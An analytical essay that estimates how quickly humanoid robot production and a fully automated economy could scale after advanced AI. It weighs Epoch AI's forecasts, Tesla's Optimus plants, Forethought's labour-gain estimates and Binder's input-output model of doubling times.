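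Extra money can't easily shorten the time it takes to build a factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Epoch AI considers 6–9 months realistic for China when demand is huge, compared with a more usual 10–12. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant can cut this to 6–10 months. Ford, for example, switched a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in 8–10 months.

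Tesla's plant in Fremont, California, is a direct test of the conversion route. Tesla made the last Model S and Model X cars there in early May 2026, and on 21 October it reported that it had started making its Optimus humanoid at the plant, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). The changeover took less than six months, close to the five that AI 2027 assumes with help from superintelligent AI. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* reports that Tesla cleared out the old car line in 46 days and designed the new line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week.

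Making a million robots takes much longer than making the first, though. Tesla has not published a production count, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors to expect production to rise slowly at first. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports that he now expects large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027, which would be about a year and a half after the last car. Build times that run only to the first product therefore leave out most of the wait. Tesla calls Optimus the hardest product it has ever had to scale up, because no supply chain for humanoids existed, which fits Epoch AI's view that parts are the tighter constraint.

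Tesla is also building a larger robot plant in Texas. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that construction began in late March 2026 and that most of the main steel frame was up by September. A Western company can apparently put up a factory shell in about six months, but it then has to install and test the equipment. Tesla's long-term target for the site is 10 million robots a year. At the output per unit of floor area that Epoch AI uses, that would take twenty plants of this size. Either Tesla expects to pack production far more tightly than any humanoid factory does today, or the target is a very long way off.

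### The forecast for 2030

Combining these constraints, Epoch AI arrives at lower humanoid numbers than the wartime comparison gave. If the shock comes at the end of 2027, companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of full-speed growth. These are its estimates of the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030:

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Optimistic |
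|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The plausible range for humanoids depends on reducer production expanding aggressively and several waves of factories opening on schedule. Making more than 15 million would probably also require simple hands.

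The top figures for humanoids and quadrupeds probably can't both be reached, because both robots use planetary reducers. Ten million humanoids would use 60 million, and 15 million quadrupeds, at four each, would use another 60 million. The total of 120 million is 40 times current output, more than the 10- to 30-fold increase that Epoch AI considers plausible. Making as many quadrupeds as possible would therefore mean making fewer humanoids.

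Growing from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027 to 5–10 million a year by the end of 2030 would mean doubling production every six to eight months. This is faster than the one-year doubling times that Forethought and Binder estimate for a self-building economy, but the robot industry would draw steel, electricity, machine tools and workers from an ordinary economy thousands of times its size. Steady growth at this rate would produce only 4.5–7.5 million humanoids in total over the three years, which could replace about 1% of the world's workers if each did the work of five people.

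AI 2027 puts robot production at a million a month, or 12 million a year, in 2028. If all of these were humanoids, output would exceed Epoch AI's plausible range and come at least two years earlier. But AI 2027 also counts vehicles and assembly-line equipment, many of which need few precision reducers. If drones and wheeled robots also count, the world passed a million a month long ago, since it makes 49 million of them a year.

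A fairer comparison is with AI 2027's first step, in which converted car plants produce 100,000 robots a month, or 1.2 million a year. If these were humanoids, that would be more than double the present reducer limit and slightly above the limit that Epoch AI expects in 2028 without a shock. The first step is therefore a stretch but not absurd. The tenfold jump that follows within months is much harder to reconcile with the supply of parts.

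Epoch AI's estimate leaves out robots building robots, which could make growth faster. Epoch AI expects this to matter only after the first few waves of production. An early example is Liuzhou, where humanoids already load machines and move materials. But assembly plants are not short of workers, so robots would speed up production more by building factories and making parts than by assembling robots.

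The other omission is management by AI, and guesses about its effect vary widely. In the online discussion *Once robots can do physical jobs*, one commenter guesses that the world would be making a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. The commenter argues that good managers can get around bottlenecks. SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than Blue Origin, and a superintelligence could think faster than any human staff and copy itself. But making a billion humanoids a year would require 2,000 times today's output of planetary reducers. A fivefold difference between two rocket companies is some evidence that management matters a great deal, but it can't justify a guess that high.

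### Could AI managers raise output tenfold?

Forethought's tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour is more careful. Forethought multiplies the gains from better workers (about 2x), better-run organisations (about 3x) and more people in manual jobs (about 2x) to get 12, which it rounds to about 10.

The first factor comes from studies of people doing similar jobs in the same firm. In one, a worker one standard deviation above average produced 1.2 times the average, so a worker three standard deviations above would produce 1.6 times the average. Another study gives 1.9 for the same comparison. Forethought rounds up to 2 because AI direction might make workers more productive than today's best.

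Forethought's readers disagreed about the shape of this distribution. David Manheim objected that it rules out a few people being many times better than the rest, which would make the potential gain larger. Benjamin Todd replied that measured output usually follows a normal distribution, and that clearly lopsided results appear mainly in elite knowledge work. Todd's point seems stronger for manual jobs.

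A bigger problem is that instructions may not turn an average worker into one of the best in a thousand. Some of the gap comes from knowing what to do next, and AI could close that part quickly. But instructions through a headset can't supply strength, stamina or practised hands. If AI direction raised the average worker's output by one standard deviation, that worker would produce 1.2 or 1.3 times as much. The gain might be smaller still on an assembly line, because the line sets the pace.

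The 3x for better-run organisations rests on broader evidence but leaves more room for error. From several studies, Forethought finds that a firm two standard deviations above average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. It uses two standard deviations instead of three because AI can't quickly improve a firm's physical equipment. That discount is sensible but may be too small, since a firm can also be more productive because it has newer machines, a better location or better staff. To the extent that the best firms have the best workers, multiplying this gain by the first one counts the same advantage twice.

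Still, AI would probably help most here, since better planning can cut waiting time without new equipment. An estimate of about 2x seems easier to defend than 3x.

Doubling the number of manual workers is the shakiest of the three. It is possible only if at least half of all workers now have non-manual jobs, and if exactly half do, every one of them would have to switch. If manual workers made up 60% of the workforce, moving everyone else into manual jobs would increase their number by 1.7x. One of Forethought's readers pointed out that manual workers far outnumber knowledge workers worldwide, and that many office workers would rather live on benefits than take a manual job. The same reader thought that high wages could draw subsistence farmers into factories while tractors replaced their labor, but this would take time and require building the tractors. Rich countries, where more people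 work in offices, could come closer to 2x.

Multiplying the low estimates (1.2x for workers, 1.7x for firms and 1.3x for extra labour) gives about 2.7x. The total gain therefore ranges from roughly threefold to tenfold, or about one and a half to just over three doublings, depending on assumptions that nobody has tested at scale.

A shortage of equipment would limit output even if all the gains in labour were achieved. Twice as many people working twice as well would quadruple effective labour. A common rule of thumb in economics gives labour about two-thirds of the weight in production and equipment one-third. By that rule, quadrupling labour without adding equipment would multiply output by only about 2.5. The full 3x gain from better organisation would bring the total to 7.5x. Output would grow less in steel mills, chip plants and power stations, where production depends mostly on equipment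 that already runs for much of the day.

Labour isn't the main constraint on robot production, so a tenfold gain in labour would not mean ten times as many robots. AI managers could help by adding night shifts, finding new suppliers and opening factories sooner. Suppose they cut six months from the year or so that companies would otherwise spend building capacity after the shock. With production doubling every six to eight months, output at the end of 2030 would be nearly twice as high, raising Epoch AI's plausible range from 5–10 million humanoids a year to roughly 10–20 million. Suppliers would then have to make 20 to 40 times as many planetary reducers as they do today.

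## How fast could a fully automated economy copy itself with today's methods?

Once the robot industry outgrows its suppliers in the ordinary economy, the mines, mills and power stations have to double as well. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates how fast that whole chain could grow if machines did all the work but every industry otherwise kept its 2017 methods. If the economy reinvested everything it made, it would double in 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours its plants ran. If people also consumed part of the output, it would double in 1.2 to 2.2 years.

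### What the tables contain

The estimate is based on input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, lists the ore, electricity and machining that go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the answers into the tables. The latest full set covers 2017.

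The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast American industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The accuracy of the steel projection is encouraging, but projecting one material five years ahead is much easier than projecting an economy whose whole mix of industries has changed.

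Binder divides the US economy into 398 industries. For each, the model records how much of every good the industry uses up per dollar of output, how much capital (equipment and structures) it holds, and how much of that capital wears out each year. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value each year, and structures lose 2–4%. Private firms hold about $27 trillion of this capital. Binder adds about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and power utilities, because factories depend on those too.

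Each year's output then has to cover four uses:

x = Ax + Dx + B(dx/dt) + c

Here x is a list of every industry's yearly output. Ax is the goods that production uses up, Dx is the replacement of worn-out capital, B(dx/dt) is new capital, and c is what people consume. (Binder leaves out foreign trade, so the economy has to make everything that the United States now imports.) To find the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and makes every industry grow at the same rate g. The equation becomes:

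gBx = (I − A − D)x

The right-hand side is what remains of each good after the economy has replaced everything it used up or wore out. (I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.) The left-hand side is how much of each good the economy has to install to grow at rate g.

### Why one mix of industries grows fastest

Each good limits the economy's growth rate to the amount of it left over each year divided by the amount already installed. The economy can't keep growing faster than the lowest of these limits.

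Suppose an economy has only construction and machinery, and nothing wears out. A dollar of yearly construction output needs $0.50 of buildings and $0.50 of machines, while a dollar of yearly machinery output needs $0.50 of buildings and $1 of machines. If the two industries produce equal output, the economy makes enough buildings to grow at 1.0 a year but only enough machines to grow at 0.67. Shifting resources from construction to machinery lowers the growth rate that building output can support and raises the rate that machine output can support. The two rates are equal at 0.76, when machinery output is 1.6 times construction output. With any other mix, a shortage of buildings or machines makes growth slower.

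With 398 industries, finding this meeting point is an eigenvalue problem. Multiplying B by the inverse of (I − A − D) gives a table M of the total output, including that of suppliers and their suppliers, needed to build the capital for one more dollar of yearly production. The equation becomes Mx = λx, where λ = 1/g. A mix of industries x that satisfies it is an eigenvector, so multiplying it by M changes its size but not its proportions. The eigenvalue λ is the number of years the economy would take to build a second set of all its capital if it stayed the same size.

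M has many eigenvalues, but most of them correspond to mixes in which some industries would have to produce negative amounts. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees that the largest eigenvalue has a mix with no negative outputs and, if all the industries depend on one another, that no other eigenvalue does. The fastest steady growth rate is therefore 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of M. (Binder arranges the equation so that the eigenvalue is the growth rate.) In real tables, some industries make nothing that the others need, but Szyld (1985), in *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution*, showed that balanced growth is still possible if each industry depends on all the others for either its running inputs or its capital.

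This rate is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output in the best mix of industries. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, a lecture on the underlying mathematics, gives two conditions for this rate to exist. The economy must produce every good that production uses, and no process can make goods from nothing. An economy that relies on human labour fails the first condition, because factories use labour but can't manufacture it. Replacing that labour with robots and computers would let the economy meet the condition. Vienneau (2014) points out in *Even If Workers Could Live On Air* that in an economy where robots build robots and nobody earns wages, the Von Neumann growth rate is also the highest possible rate of profit.

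The calculation maximises growth, whether or not anybody wants the goods. *Computation of Expansion Rates for the Generalized von Neumann Model* (Hamburger, Thompson and Weil, 1966) describes an extreme case called the "rabbit rate". If rabbits could multiply without inputs from any other industry, and did so faster than everything else in the economy, the calculation would return the rabbits' growth rate. In Binder's results, maximising growth shifts output towards heavy industry. Construction rises from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

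### An example with one industry

Take an illustrative economy with a single industry. Each dollar of yearly output needs $1 of capital and $0.45 of inputs, and capital wears out at 8% a year. Out of every dollar produced, $0.45 replaces the inputs and $0.08 replaces worn-out capital, which leaves $0.47 for expansion. Since another dollar of yearly output needs another $1 of capital:

g = (1 − 0.45 − 0.08) / 1 = 0.47

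At that rate, the economy doubles in about 1.5 years.

Now suppose the plants run for twice as many hours. The same machines make twice as much, so a dollar of yearly output needs only $0.50 of capital. The inputs stay at $0.45, because a ton of steel takes as much ore at night as it does by day. If machines age with the calendar, wear falls to $0.04 per dollar of output:

g = (1 − 0.45 − 0.04) / 0.5 = 1.02

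The doubling time falls to about 8 months. If machines wore out in proportion to use, growth would be 0.94 a year and doubling would take about 9 months. Binder finds that the assumption about wear makes little difference in the full model too. Wear in proportion to use would lower growth by about 0.025 a year under wartime-style operation and by about 0.09 if plants never stopped.

### What running hours, robots and delays do to the result

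Binder starts with free labour and adds one cost after another. The table gives the yearly growth rate after each addition, with the doubling time in brackets:

| Costs included so far | Current hours | Emergency utilisation | Continuous running |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (labour is free) | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) |
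| Mining that needs twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Construction lags | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| Consumption | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

Emergency utilisation is the output plants could sustain in a national emergency, staffed around the clock but still stopping for maintenance and tool changes. Continuous running means every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, a theoretical maximum. Binder also tests plants that run at full capacity within their existing shifts, which gives 0.77 with free labour.

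A robot economy would probably use its equipment at a rate between emergency utilisation and continuous running. Robots could service machines faster than human crews do, but equipment would still have to cool down and cutting tools would wear out. Some industries have much more room to improve. Construction works about 40 hours a week, so its equipment could in principle do four times as much, while utilities already run for the equivalent of 140 hours a week.

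Labour isn't really free, because the economy has to build the robots that replace it. Binder uses the same $30,000 robot as in the payback example, which replaces about four people because it works nearly around the clock. That price is a guess at what a mass-produced robot would cost. Binder puts the cost of today's humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but they are built in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering, and they use much the same materials as cars. A humanoid is also rarely the cheapest way to automate a job.

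**Computing.** The robots' AI runs in data centres, as does the AI that replaces office workers. Binder relies on a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that a quadrillion calculations a second may be enough to match a human brain. A person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a server that performs 30 quadrillion calculations a second could replace about 130 workers. With its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, the server costs $425,000. At $70,000 a year each, 130 workers cost $9.1 million, so the server pays for itself in about 17 days. (Binder's main text gives about a week, but the difference hardly affects growth.)

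Robots and computing together lower growth at emergency utilisation only from 0.85 to 0.79. If both cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46 and doubling takes 1.5 years, or 2.1 years at current hours. That tenfold increase cuts growth by about two-fifths, so Binder understates its effect in a later article, which says it would not affect growth significantly.

Replacing a worker could take even more than ten times the central amount of computing, because Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If it took a hundred times as much, the economy would need several years to double, by a rough extrapolation from Binder's figures. Binder replies that the cost of running AI at any given level of ability has been falling rapidly, so a high starting cost probably wouldn't last. That seems right for the long run, but a high starting cost could still slow the first few doublings.

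**Construction lags.** If a factory takes L years to start producing, the economy will be e^(gL) times larger by the time it opens. Builders therefore have to commit that much more capital in advance. In the one-industry example, growth with a lag is the value of g that solves:

g × e^(gL) = growth rate without a lag

A six-month lag lowers growth from 0.47 to 0.39 when plants run normal hours, and from 1.02 to 0.71 when they run twice as long. Delays therefore slow growth proportionally more in a fast-growing economy, but they don't stop an explosion.

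Binder's main case assumes average lags of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Builders commit materials gradually, so the average lag is only about half the construction time, and a six-month lag corresponds to a year-long project. This is a cautious assumption, since Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months. Even with a two-year average lag for structures, which implies four-year projects, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.49 per year at emergency utilisation and double in 1.4 years, if equipment arrived immediately and mining costs stayed the same.

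**Consumption.** Nothing else in the table slows growth as much as people using some of the output themselves. Binder estimates how much they would reinvest with a standard formula from Frank Ramsey's theory of saving:

g = (r − ρ) / η

Here r is the growth rate if people reinvest everything, ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Binder's results fit a ρ of about 0.1 and an η of about 1.5. At emergency utilisation, these values give (0.59 − 0.1) / 1.5, or about 0.33, which matches the table apart from rounding. Published estimates of η mostly lie between 1 and 2. In a simpler version, Binder finds that if an economy reinvests half its output, both its size and the flow of goods to people would double every 20 months.

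Today's economy reinvests far less than half. If people saved only a fifth of what was left after replacing inputs and worn-out capital, growth at emergency utilisation would be roughly 0.12 a year, and doubling would take about six years. Binder argues that competition would push saving up. If two countries start at the same size and full reinvestment gives growth of 0.8 a year, one that reinvests everything will be more than twice as large after two years as one that reinvests half. This argument is strong for rival states that fear each other, but weaker for a country whose voters would rather have houses and health care, especially if it feels safe.

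If we combine the pessimistic assumptions (current running hours, tenfold costs for robots and computing, more expensive mining, construction lags and Binder's rate of consumption), the economy would grow roughly 10% a year and double every six or seven years. That is still more than twice as fast as the world economy has grown recently.

### How far to trust the capital figures

Hamburger and colleagues made this kind of calculation earlier, applying von Neumann's model to nine-industry US tables for 1919, 1929, 1939 and 1947. They found that output could multiply by 1.9 to 2.4 in each period. Binder's growth of 0.79 multiplies output by 2.2 in a year, which falls in this range only by coincidence. Hamburger and colleagues called their rates "unreasonably high" because the tables left out labour and the stock of capital. They also stressed that such a rate describes an economy's potential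 growth, which is entirely different from its observed growth.

Binder's model includes capital and replaces labour with machines, so its result depends heavily on how accurate the capital figures are. *Bounds and Sensitivity of Growth Rates in an Input Output-Model with Consumption*, by the economist Hartmut Kogelschatz, discusses a formula for how errors affect a model with no consumption. If g is the growth rate, an error in the figures for running inputs matters about 1/g times as much as an equal error in the capital figures. At an ordinary growth rate of 0.03 a year, that is about 30 times as much, so economists could work with rough capital figures. At 0.8 a year, it is only 1.25 times as much.

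The capital data are also the coarser of the two. BEA reports capital for only about 70 groups of industries, so Binder gives each of the 398 industries the average for its group. Binder therefore treats a chip plant as needing only as much equipment per dollar of output as the average maker of computers and electronics.

In the one-industry example, if the economy needed 20% more capital than the records show, growth would fall from 0.47 to 0.38 and the doubling time would rise from 1.5 to 1.8 years. This suggests that errors of that size would change the doubling time by months. For the doubling time to be ten years instead of one, the economy would have to need several times as much capital as the records show.

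Binder also repeats the calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. This version uses 45 industries and assumes free labour and current running hours, so its results should be compared with the 0.61 in the first row of the table. Leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data Binder considers unreliable, the rates run from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average is 0.54, or a doubling time of 1.3 years. The United States rate is also 0.54 in this version, which suggests that using fewer industries lowers the estimate slightly.

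The average is reassuring, but the ranking is odd, with Germany last despite having one of the world's strongest machinery industries, and New Zealand (0.64) ahead of Japan (0.50). The spread may therefore come more from how national statisticians value capital than from how quickly each country could build factories. China, the world's largest manufacturer, is missing because Binder could not find reliable data for it.

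### How independent is Forethought's estimate?

An appendix to Forethought's research note gives two derivations of its estimate that the first robot doubling would take about a year. Both assume today's physical technology and abundant AI to control it.

One way to estimate the doubling time is to calculate how long factories take to produce their own value. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so this would take about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to shorten this by a factor of two to four, and they expect the gain from running day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing human workers. That would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

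This simplified version of Binder's calculation divides $2.6 trillion by $5.4 trillion to get a growth rate of 0.48 a year. Because new factories would help build the next ones, doubling would take 1.4 years instead of two, or about 1.7 years if capital wears out at 8% a year. The calculation leaves out the capital in the mines, power stations and construction firms that supply manufacturers, which Binder includes.

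The other calculation starts with a robot's earnings. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, so it earns $240,000. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar then allow for the cost of new factories, which owners today spread over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every two years, a factory would have to pay for itself in two, so the factory cost charged to each robot would rise fivefold. A robot also earns about five times as much in two years as in five months, which roughly offsets the increase. They estimate one to two years, then halve this, assuming that half the cost of a robot is human mental work that AI could do cheaply. They give this calculation less weight, which is sensible because the halving is a guess and determines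 whether the answer is one year or two.

A summary table gives a doubling time of about one year for both methods, but the appendix ends with the estimate that initial doubling times are likely to be "on the order of a few years". It cites solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

The factory calculation and the input-output model are not independent, because both use BEA's figures for capital and Binder helped to suggest the factory calculation. However, they reach one year in different ways. Davidson and Hadshar only get there if AI managers make factories much more productive, an effect Binder leaves out. Binder gets most of the speed from running factories for longer hours and moving the economy into the industries that grow fastest. The calculation from robot earnings is more independent, but its assumptions are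 so loose that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Binder's estimate deserves the most weight because it follows the whole supply chain.

### Does the calculation make an explosion likely?

Binder's results describe what would happen if machines could do all the work. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a post introducing a podcast interview with Binder, Vasco Grilo (2026) objects that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

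Grilo is right about the tables, and Binder largely concedes the point. Part 1 argues that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and it accepts that they may be right. But in the calculation, even pessimistic figures for construction delays and the cost of robots give growth much faster than a few per cent a year, so someone who expects growth that slow can't easily blame either. They have to argue that machines won't be able to do the work, that governments won't let them, or that owners won't reinvest enough of what the machines produce.

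It isn't always clear which of these a person means. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (Cunningham, 2026) lists several well-known people who seem to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a dramatic change in the world, including economist Tyler Cowen and AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Cunningham is unsure how much of the disagreement is about what AGI means. If AGI means an AI that can do most office work, a person could expect it soon and still reject Binder's premise, which requires machines that can also weld, dig and repair.

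Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also do physical work, since a remote worker can already operate a machine. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These examples show that skilled physical work doesn't require a human body on site, but not that machines can do it cheaply across thousands of tasks, because people used remote control mainly where sending a worker was dangerous or impossible.

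Growth depends mainly on manufacturing, construction, mining and utilities, so the premise of "full automation" doesn't require AI to replace doctors or babysitters. But machines would also have to supply the repairs, transport, software and legal advice that factories buy, because the tables include these as inputs.

Binder's model assumes no new technology after automation, so its growth rate isn't affected by the common objection to explosive growth that new ideas are getting harder to find. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites evidence that research productivity is falling sharply, which is a serious problem for forecasts in which AI speeds up growth by doing more research. The decline could still affect when full automation arrives, since getting there requires research.

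Binder argues from incentives that an explosion would actually happen. A country that allowed robots to build more robots would become vastly richer within a few years, and rivals that refused would fall behind, so Binder concludes that some country would eventually allow it. This political argument is plausible, but the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. Someone who gives full automation a 10% chance by 2040 could accept every number in Binder's model and still put the chance of an industrial explosion by then at no more than 10%.

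## How long would today's economy take to reach that speed?

A growth rate of 0.59 or 0.79 a year applies to an economy that already makes the right goods. In an online comment, Binder (posting as djbinder) distinguishes the growth that today's technology allows from the growth possible with "the stuff around today". Growth from today's equipment starts more slowly.

The first doubling is slow because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines and metals. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, machinery has 16 times its present share of output in the fastest-growing mix of industries, and primary metals 11 times. The industries that need to grow most are therefore small, and they need their own products to expand, as when machine tools are used to make more machine tools. If machinery output doubled every six months, a sixteenfold increase would take two years,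 and other industries would get few extra machines for much of that time.

### A robot sector that starts from nothing

A simple model ignores the differences between goods. Suppose investors put a share s of the existing economy's yearly output Y into an automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and so grows at rate g. Its capital K then changes at the rate:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If Y stays constant and the sector starts with no capital, the solution is:

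K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the automated sector makes as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output needs v dollars of capital, this happens when K = vY. Solving for t gives:

t = (1/g) ln(1 + gv/s)

About 13% of US GDP goes into structures, equipment and housing. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on s, because the rest is mostly consumer goods and services that an automated sector couldn't use. With s at 13%, g at 0.6 a year and v at 3 (roughly the US ratio of capital to output today), gv/s is about 14 and total output doubles in 4.5 years. If s is only 0.1%, or 130 times lower, gv/s is 1,800 and doubling takes 12.5 years, which is less than three times as long. Binder gives about five years for the first case and about twelve for the second.

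The amount of outside investment matters so little because the sector soon outgrows it. After 1.2 years, the sector adds as much capital from its own output as investors do, and its contribution keeps growing. The five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, just over 1% of GDP. An automated sector that received that much every year would match the rest of the economy in just over eight years. The growth rate matters far more. Halving g to 0.3 would lengthen the 0.1% case from 12.5 years to about 23.

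Even this simple model has a slow first doubling. With s at 13%, total output takes 4.5 years to double, then 1.8 years to double again and 1.4 years for the third doubling, approaching the automated sector's doubling time of 1.2 years. At first nearly all output comes from the old economy, which isn't growing, so the automated sector can double several times with little effect on the total.

The value of v is too high for the automated sector, because today's capital includes many houses, shops and offices. A sector that needed $3 of capital per dollar of output could grow by at most a third a year, even if it reinvested everything. Growth of 0.6 a year requires a v of about 1.7 or less, which would cut the first doubling to 3.6 years or less. On the other hand, the model assumes that investors can turn 13% of GDP into whatever the automated sector needs. Much of that money now pays for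 housebuilding, and builders can't simply switch to making lathes.

### Following 71 industries

Binder's fuller model follows 71 industries separately. It uses a condensed version of the 2017 tables, because finding the best path for 398 industries would take too long. Condensing the tables lowers the steady growth rate from 0.79 to 0.71 a year at emergency utilisation.

An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. The planner can leave an industry idle but can't run it beyond its capacity or use more of any good than the economy makes. Production methods stay the same. Net exports stay fixed, so the extra machines have to come from American factories. In the basic version, people keep consuming exactly what they consume today.

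The planner's goal is to make the economy as large as possible by the end of the period, in the fastest-growing mix. Over a long enough period, a planner with a different goal, such as producing as much electricity or as many shoes as possible, would follow nearly the same path. This result is called the turnpike theorem, by analogy with a long drive, where it is worth going out of your way to reach a motorway even if neither your home nor your destination is on it. A planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should build up the fastest-growing mix first and switch to shoe factories near the end. Over two or three years, the goal matters more. A planner who wanted only electricity could presumably double it a little sooner than Binder's results suggest, but with slower growth later.

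The table gives the years until electricity and other utilities reach each multiple of their present output, if new plants start producing immediately:

| Case | Twice today's output | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Robots and computing included, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Robots and computing included, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

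At emergency utilisation, the first three doublings take 2.4, 1.4 and 1.1 years. The steady doubling time in this version of the model is 1.0 years, so the economy has almost reached full speed by the third doubling. The cost of robots and computing adds only 0.2 years to the first doubling, while running plants around the clock saves almost two years.

Binder uses utilities as a measure of the whole economy because every industry needs energy. Utilities are also the slowest to grow of the industries that matter for growth. Machinery and primary metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. An industrial explosion would therefore appear in machine tool orders well before it appeared in electricity statistics.

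Reusing existing assets would help only a little. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of it in housing, shops, offices and health care. Binder lets the planner demolish some of this and reuse the parts, but even an unrealistically high recovery rate brings the first doubling of utilities forward by only a few months. People are using most of these assets, and a house contains little that helps to build a factory. Converting car plants, as in AI 2027, could still greatly speed up robot production, but it would help the wider economy much less.

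The number of robots grows much faster than electricity generation. At emergency utilisation and a price of $30,000 each, it rises from near zero to about 20 million around year four and to hundreds of millions by year eight. Binder finds this broadly comparable to Epoch AI's estimate of robot production. A stock of 20 million that doubles every year implies production of roughly 14 million a year, near the top of the 5–15 million that Binder cites from Epoch AI as plausible for 2030 after a demand shock. But Binder's figure covers only the United States and Epoch AI's covers the world, so the two agree less closely than they appear to. The model's 71 industries also don't list precision gearboxes separately, so it can't represent a shortage of them.

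### Building delays and reinvestment

Binder estimates that construction lags average 0.3 to 0.5 years across all capital, based on six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment. These lags lengthen the first doubling of utilities at emergency utilisation from 2.4 years to about 4. Each month of lag adds more than three months to the doubling because a late machine tool also delays every machine it would have made.

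People would also want to share in the growth. If consumption stays at today's level, the share of GDP going into investment passes 60% by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Binder accepts that no real economy would hold consumption down for so long. In one alternative, consumption grows steadily after the first year, but it can't start sooner because several industries already sell consumers everything they can spare. Even with fairly rapid growth in consumption, utilities double in about 3.2 years, assuming no lags.

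In another version, Binder limits the share of GDP that goes into investment, including the replacement of worn-out equipment, but never lets the consumption of any good fall below today's level. These are the results for utilities at emergency utilisation:

| Maximum share invested | Average lag | First doubling | Further time to second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
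| 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

Investing more than about 70% of GDP brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling and calls a 30% investment rate conservative. But American private investment is about 18% of GDP today. At a 20% rate, utilities take just under six years to double without lags, and a six-month lag would probably raise this to about seven. The shorter estimates therefore depend on a large rise in investment. High returns or fear of a rival could cause that, but the tables are not evidence that they would.

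The second doubling is faster in every case, though not yet at full speed. With 50% investment and a six-month lag, it takes 2.3 years (about 28 months), compared with Binder's steady doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output.

### Which assumptions make the estimate too fast or too slow

Binder's estimate counts from the point when machines can already do every job. It includes the time needed to build the robots, but not the years needed to work out how a machine should lay pipes or repair a crane. The estimate is therefore too short for anyone counting from the arrival of AI that can do office work. Forethought expects the automation of physical work to come later than that, because physical tasks are more varied, data about them cost more to collect, and real objects cause problems that computer files don't. Even after full automation, investors might take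 a while to move their money, and the first automated building sites would probably be slower than later ones.

Starting from today's economy has the opposite effect. By the time machines can do everything, companies will probably have spent years expanding the production of robots and machinery, so less of the economy will need rearranging. AI-directed human labour could also help before robots take over. Even a threefold gain, well short of Forethought's tenfold estimate, would make a considerable difference if companies used it to produce capital goods. A country with a very large machinery industry, such as China, might also complete its first doubling sooner than the United States.

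The estimate assumes that net exports stay fixed, so it is too slow for a single country, which could buy machine tools abroad. The assumption matters less if every country is trying to expand at once, because few would then have machine tools to spare.

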